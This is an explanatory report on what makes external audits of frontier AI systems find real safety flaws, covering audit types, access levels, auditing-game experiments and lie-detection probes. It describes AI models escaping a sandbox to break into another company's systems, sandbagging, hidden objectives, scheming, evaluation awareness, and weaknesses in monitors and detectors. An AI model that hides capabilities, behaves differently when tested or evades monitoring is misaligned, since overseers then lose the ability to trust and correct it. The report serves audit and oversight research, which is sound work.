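# What determines whether external audits of frontier AI systems find real safety flaws

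## What an external audit is, and what counts as a real flaw

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI models, together with the software around them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the cutoff at performance no more than a year behind the state of the art. In an external audit, people outside the company that builds such a system (the developer) examine the system or the company's safety claims and practices.

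Developers test their own models, often heavily. But much of the information outsiders need to judge the results is confidential, some of it for good reason, and interpreting it takes expertise. Brundage and colleagues conclude that publishing more information is not enough and that independent experts need to examine the private material. They use "audit" only for rigorous checks with deep access to such material. In this report, the word also covers tests by people with only a customer's access.

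Some audits find a way past a safeguard that everyone had relied on, while others find only minor problems, such as a badly worded footnote. Luck and talent explain some of the difference, but so do choices made before the audit begins about who the auditors are, what they can examine, how long they have, and what happens to their findings.

### The five kinds of audit

Model testing is the most common kind of external audit. Evaluators give a model tasks or questions and score what it does. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that outside evaluators have mostly worked this way, using a programming interface to test a saved version of the model before release. The result is a measurement, such as the length of software task the model can complete. Some evaluators bring their own tests and others rerun the developer's. Rerunning tests can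 expose scoring errors, or results that shift with small changes in a question's wording, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

In red-teaming, people deliberately try to make a system or its safeguards fail, using the tricks a malicious user might use, and hand over the attacks that work. They can also target systems other than the model. In March 2026, one staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses to monitor AI agents working inside the company. Charnock and colleagues report that the exercise exposed several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

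A third kind of audit examines a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The risk reports that some developers publish are early forms of safety cases. Reviewers trace the reasoning from test results to conclusion, look for weak inferences or unstated assumptions, and write a judgement, often claim by claim. The weakness of this method, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, is that documents describe the system as its designers intended it, which may differ from what is running.

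Incident investigation starts after something has gone wrong. Investigators use whatever evidence the event left behind (logs, transcripts of what the AI agents did, staff recollections) to explain what happened and why. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating one such incident. OpenAI's models had escaped a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

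Finally, in an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work within the developer for weeks or months, with access to systems, staff and documents much like an employee's. They can examine things that no outside interface exposes, such as whether monitoring covers the agents that could do the most damage, or whether anybody follows up on an alarm. They report to the developer as they go and, under most proposals, to the public. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced a four-month assessment at OpenAI with six evaluators. They will study whether models try to subvert the controls placed on them during training, evaluation and internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

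These kinds of audit overlap. METR's three weeks of red-teaming at Anthropic were also the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. Charnock and colleagues count the six-day visit to OpenAI as embedded too, though it was short.

An auditor with black-box access sees only a model's inputs and outputs. White-box access adds the model's weights (the numbers set by training) or its internal activity as it runs. Neither term covers access to documents, staff or monitoring systems, which matter more than the weights for several kinds of audit. Brundage and colleagues combine all these forms of access into a scale of four AI Assurance Levels.

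### Substantive and superficial findings

A substantive finding is one that, if true, changes an estimate of serious harm or a decision about training, use or release. A superficial finding is also correct, but it concerns wording, documentation or minor behaviour and changes no such estimate or decision.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports contain clear examples of both. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR checked five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. Anthropic had given "public safety reasons" for removing one of them, and METR thought "public safety and operational security reasons" would be a better label. METR's label is probably better, but the correction doesn't change anyone's view of the risk.

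METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) provides the substantive example. Anthropic had argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. The argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, whose most important question was whether the model could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR obtained the questionnaire and saw that the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. An employee who put the chance at 0.1 percent would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45 percent. So the survey could not show that the risk was very low, whatever the employees believed.

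METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but because of its own evaluations and because nobody had credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field during months of public use. The reviewers wrote that they would likely have disagreed if they had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone.

METR grades its objections as minor, significant or critical, based on whether they threaten the report's key conclusion. It graded this one significant, and the objection did not threaten the conclusion because other evidence supported it. The finding is still substantive by the definition above, because it removed the main support for an estimate of catastrophic risk, and the next such survey may have no outside evidence to support its conclusion.

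### Why counting findings misleads

The number of issues an audit lists is an unreliable way to judge it, as the same METR review shows. Anthropic had written that none of the survey's 16 participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of them had never directly answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and another small point, so it removed both issues from an updated version of its review. That shortened the list, but the survey was still too coarse to support the conclusion.

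A count of findings also doesn't show how many flaws the audit missed. Finding ten flaws is an excellent result if the system had twelve, but a poor one if it had two hundred. The detection rate, which is the share of existing flaws that an audit finds, would be more useful, but it can be measured only when someone already knows what the flaws are.

A count of flaws also depends on what is included. Software engineers have studied this in code review, in which other programmers read a piece of code before it goes into use. Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, classified everything that reviewers found in nine reviews at a company making engineering software, which yielded 388 defects, and in 23 reviews by university students, which yielded 371. About 75 percent of the findings had no effect on the software's visible function. They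 were problems such as unclear names, missing comments and awkward structure, which make code harder to understand or change. Functional defects, which can make a program fail, were about 20 percent of the industrial findings and 13 percent of the students'. The rest were false alarms.

Those three quarters of the findings were not necessarily trivial. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite experiments in which programmers took 28 percent longer to add a feature to a badly structured program than to a well-structured one that did the same job. They also had no data linking the type of a defect to its severity. And the programmers had tested their code before anyone reviewed it, which had presumably removed many of the functional defects. An external auditor who arrives after a developer's own testing should likewise expect a different mix of flaws from the one the developer started with. But in audits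 too, you can tell little about one kind of finding from a total made up mostly of another kind, so an audit with forty remarks may contain eight that matter, or none.

*Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) compared what people at Microsoft wanted from code review with what reviews produced. In a survey of 165 managers and 873 programmers, 44 percent of each group named finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code. But of 570 comments from real reviews, only 14 percent dealt with defects, while 29 percent suggested improvements to readability, style and the like. Of the 78 comments about defects, 65 concerned small logic errors and five concerned security.

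Comments are a rough measure, since the length of a discussion doesn't show how serious the problem is, but the interviews support the same conclusion. Programmers told Bacchelli and Bird that some reviewers comment on formatting because it is easy, and one senior developer had watched colleagues do so while missing security problems in the same code. The survey suggests a reason, because respondents thought that finding defects required a deeper understanding of the change than any other purpose of review. A reviewer who has not understood the code can still look busy by commenting on its layout. The same can happen in an audit, where someone who has not understood a developer's safety argument can still comment on its footnotes.

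### Four chances in a row

For a flaw to be found and dealt with, several things have to go right in turn. It must lie within the scope of the audit, meaning the questions, systems and dates that the auditors may examine. The access they have must make it visible. A reviewer must notice it. Then somebody must report it, and somebody must act on the report. Each step matters only if the earlier ones have succeeded, so the overall chance is a product of conditional chances:

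P(found and acted on) = P(in scope) × P(visible, if in scope) × P(noticed, if visible) × P(reported and acted on, if noticed)

This chain was made up for this report to help explain the topic and does not come from the audit literature. Suppose, for illustration, that a system has 100 serious flaws and the four chances are 0.6, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.9.

| Link | Chance | Flaws remaining out of 100 | Overall chance if this link alone were perfect |
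|---|---|---|---|
| In scope | 0.6 | 60 | 0.32 |
| Visible with the access given | 0.7 | 42 | 0.27 |
| Noticed by a reviewer | 0.5 | 21 | 0.38 |
| Reported and acted on | 0.9 | 19 | 0.21 |

The overall chance is 0.19, although no single link looks terrible. Hiring much better reviewers, who notice 80 percent of the flaws they can see, would raise it to 0.30. Even perfect reviewers would only raise it to 0.38, because the other 62 in every 100 flaws are out of scope, invisible or ignored.

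When one step in an audit almost always fails, improving the other steps is wasted effort. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes this point about the Hugging Face incident. The trouble arose long before OpenAI had a finished model to release, so tests on the final version could not have caught it, however many testers took part.

The links also affect one another. Suppose the developer widens the scope to cover 90 percent of the flaws but gives the same auditors the same number of days. If they examine each area less closely and now notice 35 percent of what they can see, the overall chance is 0.20, almost the same as before.

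### Why compare with software, and where the comparison may fail

Software review is a useful comparison because researchers have measured its results since Michael Fagan set out a formal method of code inspection in 1976. Davila and Nunes (2021), in *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review*, found 139 papers on the newer, informal kind of review alone. External audits of AI have no comparable body of research. The first embedded assessment took place in 2026, and in September of that year Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that there was still no standard for what a rigorous audit involves.

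Most of the software evidence is about the third link, noticing. In a typical study, the code is in scope by design and the reviewer can read all of it. Someone auditing an AI system often has neither advantage, so detection rates from software studies are at best a guide to how often auditors notice flaws that are in scope and that they have enough access to find.

Even there the comparison is loose. A programmer can look at a line of code and see that a "less than" should be a "greater than", but a model's behaviour comes from an enormous quantity of numbers that nobody wrote and nobody can read that way. White-box tools give only partial views, so auditors mostly have to infer flaws from behaviour.

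Flaws in models also differ from software bugs, which sit in a particular place and usually make the program fail every time it meets the same conditions. A model's flaw is more often a tendency to misbehave some fraction of the time, in some circumstances. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 uses. An auditor who runs 100 tests has less than a 10 percent chance of seeing it even once, and needs about 3,000 tests for a 95 percent chance. It is also not always clear how strong a tendency must be to count as a flaw. METR complained in the sabotage review that Anthropic never gave a rough idea of how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would be compatible with the model having dangerous goals. Software measures such as defect density, the number of defects per thousand lines of code, have no obvious counterpart for models.

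That arithmetic holds only if the model behaves the same in tests as in use. Unlike code, a model may show evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognises it is being tested and acts differently. Krywko describes an experiment in which Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, kept the tasks constant and varied whom the model believed it was talking to. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when they believed they were talking to staff of AI companies. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do. METR made evaluation awareness its main disagreement with Anthropic's sabotage report, because a model that recognises artificial scenarios can pass them without being safe.

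The comparison holds better for the things around the model. Monitoring systems, access permissions and sandboxes are software, and their faults stay in one place where a reviewer can read them. A risk report is a document, and engineers have long inspected documents as well as code. Mäntylä and Lassenius mention an industrial study of document inspections in which only 17 percent of the faults found would have reached the code.

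## Deciding what is audited and what the auditors may see

Whoever commissions an audit decides its scope and what the auditors can access before the work starts. The developer usually has to agree, so both decisions depend as much on negotiation as on a judgement about where the flaws are likely to be.

### Why the final version is not enough

Until recently, outside evaluators often got only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. In September 2026, Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming (covertly pursuing goals their developers did not intend), gave three reasons why pre-release tests of the final model miss incidents like the attack on Hugging Face. It credits these reasons to earlier writers.

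Developers use new models internally, often long before release, and some of the most severe risks may arise during that time. For example, a model could run itself on the company's computers without permission or tamper with its successor's training. Many risks also depend on the procedures and controls around a model, which nobody can examine by testing a copy of it. Apollo's remaining reason is evaluation awareness, which makes the tests weaker evidence even about the version tested.

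Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, because it is becoming an embedded evaluator itself, but the point about timing is hard to dispute.

The final version of a model may also have flaws that it no longer shows. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that a scheming model escapes detection only if it is good at choosing when to misbehave and nobody understands its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do in other situations. Earlier in training, it may not yet meet both conditions. A bad tendency might appear halfway through training and later become hidden, so tests of intermediate versions could catch flaws that tests of the final version miss. Apollo thinks this is likely but is very uncertain, and it acknowledges that nobody has yet seen a scheming model emerge outside an experiment.

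Apollo proposes three depths of access to a training run. The shallowest lets evaluators test intermediate versions of the model without seeing any training data. The next lets them inspect the data, including the tasks the model practised on and the records of what it did. The deepest also lets them review the developer's decisions during training. For example, staff might notice alarming passages in a model's written reasoning and respond by training it on nicer-looking reasoning. Each correction might be sensible, but after enough rounds the developer has in effect trained the model to look good, and evaluators could discover this only from a log of the corrections.

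An audit's findings can depend on which version of a model is tested. Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and recommended that Anthropic not deploy it. When Apollo later tested the released version, the rate of scheming had halved in a setting where the model was given no goal and no nudge, but had not changed significantly in one where testers pushed it strongly towards a goal. Testing only the early version would therefore have overstated the released model's tendency to scheme in the first setting. Apollo is still unsure whether its recommendation was right or too cautious.

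Testing during training also has a practical advantage, because evaluators can work while the training run is still going on. Tests of the final version delay its release, which is probably one reason they are so short.

### Why developers set limits

Developers have several reasons, of varying merit, for refusing auditors full access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, name trade secrets and the privacy of personal data as the main ones. Even the access customers get carries some risk, since outsiders have used it to work out features of a model's design, extract training text, train cheaper imitations and find ways around safeguards.

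Giving auditors deeper access carries greater risks. Brundage and colleagues mention theft or sabotage of the weights, as well as legal obstacles such as privacy law and export controls, which may bar foreign nationals from seeing certain information. Auditors who work for several developers might also carry one company's secrets to another. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators on site may come across sensitive material by accident, and that hosting them takes up staff time. Developers may also worry that evaluators will uncover something improper. That is a weaker reason to limit access, because it would keep auditors from finding the problems they are there to find.

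Apollo distinguishes secrets that are valuable only in bulk from secrets that can be stated in a sentence. Training data is mostly the first kind, so the developer can let auditors analyse it on the company's own machines and limit how much they can copy out. A change to a training algorithm is the second kind. An auditor who has understood it can't forget it, and the usual protection is a confidentiality agreement. So it may be easier to show an auditor a million transcripts than one page of design notes. Apollo also suggests starting with old training runs, whose secrets have lost some of their value, or with the slice of data between two versions that behave very differently.

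Auditors also need to keep their test questions private, because a test loses its value once the developer can prepare for it, as Bucknall, Trager and Osborne point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025). In principle, a secure computing environment can run the auditor's tests on the developer's model without revealing either to the other party. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, have tried one such system, but Brundage and colleagues reported in January 2026 that the trials had covered only small models that were not in commercial use.

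Many evaluators want much more access than developers have usually given. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls for the same access that a developer's highly privileged employees have, with exceptions for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties. The signatories include people who run evaluation organisations. The letter states what they think credible work requires, but gives no evidence of how many more flaws they would find with this access.

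### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues have tried to link an audit's scope, time and access to the confidence it can support. Their AI Assurance Levels run from AAL-1 to AAL-4, and each level includes the access of the levels below it. Grey-box access first appears at AAL-2 and exposes part of a model's internal workings, which is more than black-box access does and less than white-box access does.

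| Level | Time | What the auditors see | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions through an interface, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; practice that departs from the documents; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; complete safety cases; samples of training logs; staff interviews; past incidents | Problems in whatever they did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
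| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to every model; training data; any process or decision they choose | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across the company's computers; inspections at short notice | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1 the auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions cover one system for a short time. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing through an interface produced no evidence of a particular dangerous ability. At AAL-2 they rely mainly on evidence they have gathered themselves, for example by rerunning some of the company's tests and checking that the model they examined is the one in use. They still assume that nobody is actively deceiving them. At AAL-3 they mostly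 stop assuming this, and AAL-4 is meant to hold up even against deception by someone with ample resources. Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

They think all frontier AI should get at least an AAL-1 audit, and that the leading companies should soon aim for AAL-2. They suggest that leading companies could be defined as those that have, in the past year, produced a system within three months of the best available. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 the peak of existing practice and expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year. They expected the two highest levels to take until at least 2027, even with heavy investment.

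The levels help readers interpret an audit report, because they make it harder to present three weeks with an interface as proof that a company has no safety problems. But the lists of what each level can and can't detect are based on expert judgement, not on measured detection rates. Real audits also don't always fit the levels. METR's three weeks inside Anthropic were as short as an AAL-1 audit but included internal monitoring systems, which AAL-1 leaves out. A buyer with a fixed budget may well prefer that combination to several months with an interface, depending on what they want to know.

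### Do auditors with deeper access find more?

The argument for looking inside models is older than the current interest in embedded evaluators. In 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Apollo Research, which contributed to their paper, gives the basic reason in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). Inputs and outputs can show that a model behaves in a certain way, while techniques that look inside may also explain why. An explanation gives more confidence about untested cases.

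Researchers can test audits by planting a flaw in a model and seeing who finds it, an exercise known as an auditing game. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 with a language model they had trained to have a hidden objective. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with access to the weights and training data uncovered the objective, while the team limited to an ordinary interface did not.

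That result suggests that deep access helps, but the evidence is weak. Only one team had to work through the interface, and a different team might have succeeded with the same access. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the weights from that of the training data. If the training data revealed the objective, a developer could share the data and withhold the weights.

Deeper access helped less in a harder game at the UK AI Security Institute. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied sandbagging, in which a model hides how capable it is. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately did badly on some tests. A second team of three or four people had to work out which ones. They had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are small programs trained to recognise signs of deception in a model's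 internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and accusing all three honest models.

The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, which is deeper access than most outside evaluators have. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer restored its full performance, and this exposed the sandbagging model they had missed. But some honest models also improved with training, so the auditors still classified only two of the five correctly, slightly fewer than random guessing would get on average.

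The first team had designed all five models to defeat the auditors, and the honest ones had quirks that made them look suspicious. A flaw that arises by accident might be easier to find. The experiment also had only one team of auditors, so it can't establish a general detection rate. It does show a drawback of access that people debating the issue tend to overlook. The probes gave the auditors correct evidence about one sandbagger but also raised false alarms, and the auditors had trouble deciding which signals to trust.

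A larger experiment replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, so each audit could be repeated many times. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and trained them not to confess. The agent audited each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each audit, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right.

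With an ordinary chat interface, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of audits. The best tools, all black-box, raised that to between 52 and 58 percent. They used a second AI model to write a wide variety of prompts, ran them all and returned the results. White-box tools helped less, raising the average from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on one of the easier groups of models. One of them, which was designed to steer the model's internal activity towards honesty, cut overall success to 22.3 percent.

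Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced good evidence that the agent failed to use. It called the tools too rarely, couldn't distinguish useful evidence from noise, or didn't turn what it saw into the right hypothesis. An experienced human might make better use of the same tools. The white-box tools also didn't include the training data, which the successful team in the Marks game had. So the experiment doesn't refute the case for deep access, but it is a reason to avoid arranging access that the auditors have no good way to use.

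### How far access, data and computing power can replace one another

Goyal and colleagues tried to measure the value of access more systematically. They asked how much of a model an auditor needs to see, how many queries the auditor needs to make, and how much computing power the analysis takes. If more queries can make up for less access, an auditor could negotiate for more queries when a developer is reluctant to grant more access.

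Their simulated auditor is a probe, a small neural network trained to do one audit task from labelled examples. They vary three things:

- **Access** starts with the model's final output. The next step adds the numerical scores behind that output, and later steps add the model's hidden layers, which are the stages of calculation between input and output, starting from the one nearest the output.
- **Data** is the number of queries to the model or, for language models, the number of transcripts.
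- **Compute** is the size of the probe, measured by how many adjustable numbers it has.

The researchers trained a probe for every combination of queries and layers of access, 64 times over, and recorded how well it did. Joining the combinations that perform equally well gives a curve, like a contour line on a map. If 500 more queries improve the probe as much as one more layer of access, an auditor can trade one for the other.

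#### Estimating unfairness

In the first task, the probe estimates how differently a model treats two groups of people. If f(x) is the model's prediction for a person x, and A marks which group the person belongs to, the fairness gap is:

gap = | average of f(x) where A = 1 − average of f(x) where A = 0 |

Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small models with gaps of different sizes and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate. A larger probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was reasonably large. Seeing inside the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor who can see the outputs already has the relevant kind of information and just needs more of it.

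#### Catching a developer who swaps answers

In the second task's scenario, the auditor asks about one input, and a dishonest developer secretly returns the model's answer to a different one. The probe has to distinguish honest answers from swapped ones, using 1,500 small models.

Goyal and colleagues score this task with AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The probe gives each answer a suspicion score. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen swapped answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one:

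AUROC = P(score of a swapped answer > score of an honest answer)

Ties count as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 means every swapped answer ranks above every honest one.

When the probe saw only the model's yes-or-no prediction, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of the probe's size or the number of queries. The numerical score behind the prediction added 0.08 on average, and the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added another 0.05, probably because it still carried information about the input that later layers had lost. More data helped only up to about 100 queries per model. Here, more queries did not make up for seeing only the answer, at least for an auditor who judges each answer on its own. A human could try asking about several similar inputs and looking for inconsistent answers,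 which the probe could not do.

#### Detecting lies

The task closest to a frontier audit used four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each model received instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and then a user asked it whether a statement was true. The probe was used to classify the reply as a lie or not, with access to the question and the reply but not the instructions.

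Giving the probe the hidden layer nearest the output raised the AUROC by about 0.13 on average, and each layer added after that raised it by 0.01 or less. The table gives the average AUROC with and without that first layer. The figure for 100 transcripts without hidden layers is approximate because it was calculated by subtracting the reported gain.

| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
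| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Thirty times as much data did not quite make up for the missing layer. Nor did more compute, since a probe 25 times larger raised the AUROC by at most 0.035 when it had 3,000 transcripts. The averages hide large differences between models, though. With the text alone, the AUROC was 0.91 for Gemma and 0.78 for Mistral, and full access raised it by 0.08 and 0.21, respectively. Mistral was also the only model for which more data could make up for missing hidden layers. An access requirement based on a study of one model may therefore be wrong for another.

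These detectors would be less useful in practice than their scores suggest. A detector with an AUROC of 0.98 might catch 90 percent of lies while wrongly flagging 5 percent of honest replies. If one reply in 1,000 is a lie, 100,000 replies contain 100 lies. The detector would catch 90 of them but also flag about 5,000 honest replies, so fewer than 2 percent of the replies it flags would be lies.

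More seriously, Goyal and colleagues found that the probes did much worse on kinds of lie they had not been trained on, such as a model denying that it knows the answer to a question from a user who has stated a harmful intention. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind of lie to 0.67 on new ones. On one kind it was close to chance, at 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral. More training data often made the probes slightly worse at detecting new kinds of lie, and more access had the same effect for some kinds. The probes had probably learned to recognize instructed lies, or even traces of the instruction itself, rather than lying in general.

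#### From probes to people

The experiments help show whether a certain kind of evidence is available at a given level of access. If a small probe can find signs of lying in one hidden layer, better methods might find more. Goyal and colleagues therefore treat each score as a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve with the same resources.

They are much less informative about how well a human team would do. The probe was trained to detect a known target, using thousands of labelled examples. An auditor of a new frontier model has no such labels and may not know what kind of flaw to look for. But a human can choose each question based on the last answer, read internal documents and ask an engineer why something looks odd. The grid includes none of this, although the researchers note that others could extend it to documentation, logs and the length of the audit.

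The access an auditor should negotiate for depends on the question the audit is meant to answer. An auditor checking for unequal treatment can reasonably give up internal access in exchange for a large allowance of queries, but one who suspects that the developer may be altering the evidence shouldn't accept that trade. An auditor working on lie detection may do better to get the internal activity of a single layer than to negotiate at length for all the others.

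### Evaluation awareness

All these comparisons depend on the model behaving the same way during the audit as it does elsewhere. It may not do so if it can tell that it is being evaluated (evaluation awareness). Apollo Research (2026) is particularly concerned about models that have this awareness and can also deceive.

An example with invented numbers shows the damage. Suppose you think there is a 10 percent chance that a model is dangerous. A safe model passes your test 95 percent of the time, and a dangerous one that doesn't recognise the test passes 20 percent of the time. A pass should lower your estimate of the danger to about 2 percent. Now suppose the dangerous model does recognise the test and passes 90 percent of the time. A pass then lowers your estimate only to 9.5 percent, so you have learned almost nothing. A thousand more tests of the same kind won't help much, because the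 model can recognise those too.

Evaluation awareness is already a practical problem. *Scheming research*, Apollo Research's list of its published work and model assessments, reports strong evaluation awareness and evidence of sandbagging in its September 2025 entry for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In May 2026, Apollo found a higher rate of evaluation awareness in Meta's model Muse Spark than in any model it had previously assessed.

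Apollo was asked to look at the alignment risks of one version of Claude Opus 4.6, but in February 2026 it declined to provide any formal assessment. The entry in its list gives no reason. A refusal is still a legitimate outcome, and people who commission audits should plan for it. An evaluator who can't support a conclusion does less harm by withholding it than by issuing a weak one that others will read as approval.

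Evaluators have a few ways to look beyond a model's behaviour in tests, but none is reliable alone. They can read the model's written reasoning, which is the source of much of what researchers know about sandbagging, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a briefing from the AI policy think tank IAPS. But newer models are less likely to write that they recognise a test, so this method gives less warning. Evaluators with white-box access can also look for signs of this recognition in the model's internal activity, though the lie-detection results suggest that a detector trained on one kind of case may fail on another.

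Auditors can also examine what the model did outside of tests. A developer's logs of internal use record real tasks with real consequences, which a model is less likely to treat as tests. To get these logs, auditors need a wider audit scope more than they need white-box access. The best way to address evaluation awareness may therefore be to let auditors examine more of the company, even without giving them more access to the model.

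### Choosing scope and access for a particular claim

It is easier to decide what auditors may see by starting from a specific safety claim and asking what evidence could show it to be false. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends building audits this way, around the developer's own claims. General arguments about how much access auditors deserve tend to repeat the same points without settling the question.

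Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) gives four such claims. They concern subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods its developer uses to align and control it or its successors. Apollo Research is also using these four claims, posed as questions, to organise its pilot at OpenAI. The table lists the scope and access an auditor would plausibly need to check each claim.

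| Claim | What has to be in scope | What the auditors need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | The whole training run | Training data, practice tasks and rewards, and a log of the developer's corrections |
| Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards subversion | Intermediate versions as well as the final one | The model's written reasoning, and some internal activity to check for evaluation awareness |
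| No model attempted subversion in internal use | The company's own use of its models | Logs, and the staff who respond to alarms |
| People would notice subversive reasoning | The monitoring systems, and any training that affected the reasoning | Unedited reasoning, and permission to attack the monitors |

An interface to the final model would help auditors check only one of these four claims, and even then it wouldn't solve the problem of evaluation awareness. White-box access to the weights isn't the main requirement for checking any of them, though it gets most of the attention.

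Claims that something never happened are especially hard to check. Suppose a company has a million logs of internal use and ten of them contain an attempt at subversion. An auditor who reads a random sample of 10,000 has only about a 10 percent chance of seeing any of the ten. To assess such a claim usefully, the auditor needs either a way to search all the logs or good reason to believe that the company's monitors would have caught the attempts.

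Auditors can test other claims with much less access. If a developer says that its model treats two groups of customers equally, auditors can probably check this by sending enough queries through an interface. If it says that a model is too weak to help with a dangerous task, the auditors should test a version with its safeguards removed, as Brundage and colleagues advise, because a refusal doesn't show that the model lacks the ability. They don't need to see the model's internals for this. To test whether the safeguards work, they need a version that still has them.

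A weakness of starting from claims is that the developer chooses what to claim. A company could make four careful claims about subversion and none about the security of its weights. Auditors therefore need some freedom to follow up on what they find. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers give evaluators any further information they request, or a specific reason for refusing. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident had less freedom, since they had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance.

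When a developer refuses access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues think the auditors should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do when a client withholds records. Even when the refusal is justified, the auditors have to limit their conclusion to what they could examine. If they have seen only the final version through an interface, they can report that they found no subversion in that version under those conditions, but not that the training was sound. The developer shouldn't cite their work as evidence that it was.

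## Choosing reviewers: expertise and familiarity with the system

Auditors can miss a flaw even when it is in scope and they have enough access to see it. The advice to hire experienced people is ambiguous, because "experienced" can mean several things. General experience is the amount of programming or reviewing someone has done anywhere. Expertise is knowledge of a particular kind of flaw, such as mistakes in encryption. Familiarity is knowledge of the particular system under review. For example, a programmer with a thirty-year career may know little about encryption and nothing about the bank whose code is under review, while a junior employee of the bank may know that code better than anyone.

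Software researchers often use "expertise" to mean several different things, including general experience and familiarity with the system, which makes their results look more consistent than they are. The distinction matters for hiring because familiarity predicts good reviewing much better than general experience does.

### Where the case for expertise comes from

Rigby, German and colleagues (2014) write in *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects* that expertise has long been considered the most important predictor of how well a review works. One of the works they cite for this is *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997), which analyzes an experiment at Lucent Technologies, a maker of telephone equipment.

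Over 18 months, the researchers followed 88 inspections of code for a new compiler, a program that translates what programmers write into a form a machine can use. Of the 11 regular reviewers, six were developers building the compiler and five were developers working on other projects. The researchers drew each inspection team from this pool at random, and varied the size of the teams and whether one team or two inspected the same code. They counted a problem as a defect only if fixing it changed how the program ran.

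*What Makes Inspections Work?*, by Porter and Votta, reports that the size of the code, its function and the presence of two particular reviewers explained about half the variation in the number of defects that code inspections found. The published breakdown implies that the two reviewers accounted for about 18 percent and the code's size and function for about 28 percent. The way the researchers organised the inspections explained only 3 percent.

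Who did the reviewing mattered a great deal, but Porter and colleagues did not measure experience, and their data don't show that expertise set reviewers B and F apart. All 11 reviewers had been with the organisation for at least five years, had similar backgrounds and had received training in inspection. B and F were also both building the compiler, so familiarity might explain their influence, although their four colleagues on the project did not stand out in the final analysis.

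The experiment is better evidence that reviewers differ in ability than that any particular qualification makes them good. Based on this, someone hiring auditors could reasonably ask what candidates have found before and give less weight to how long they have worked.

### General experience

In one test, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known security vulnerabilities of three common types. No developer found all seven, and more experienced developers were not reliably more accurate or effective. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so a long list of findings may partly reflect a reviewer's willingness to report doubtful ones.

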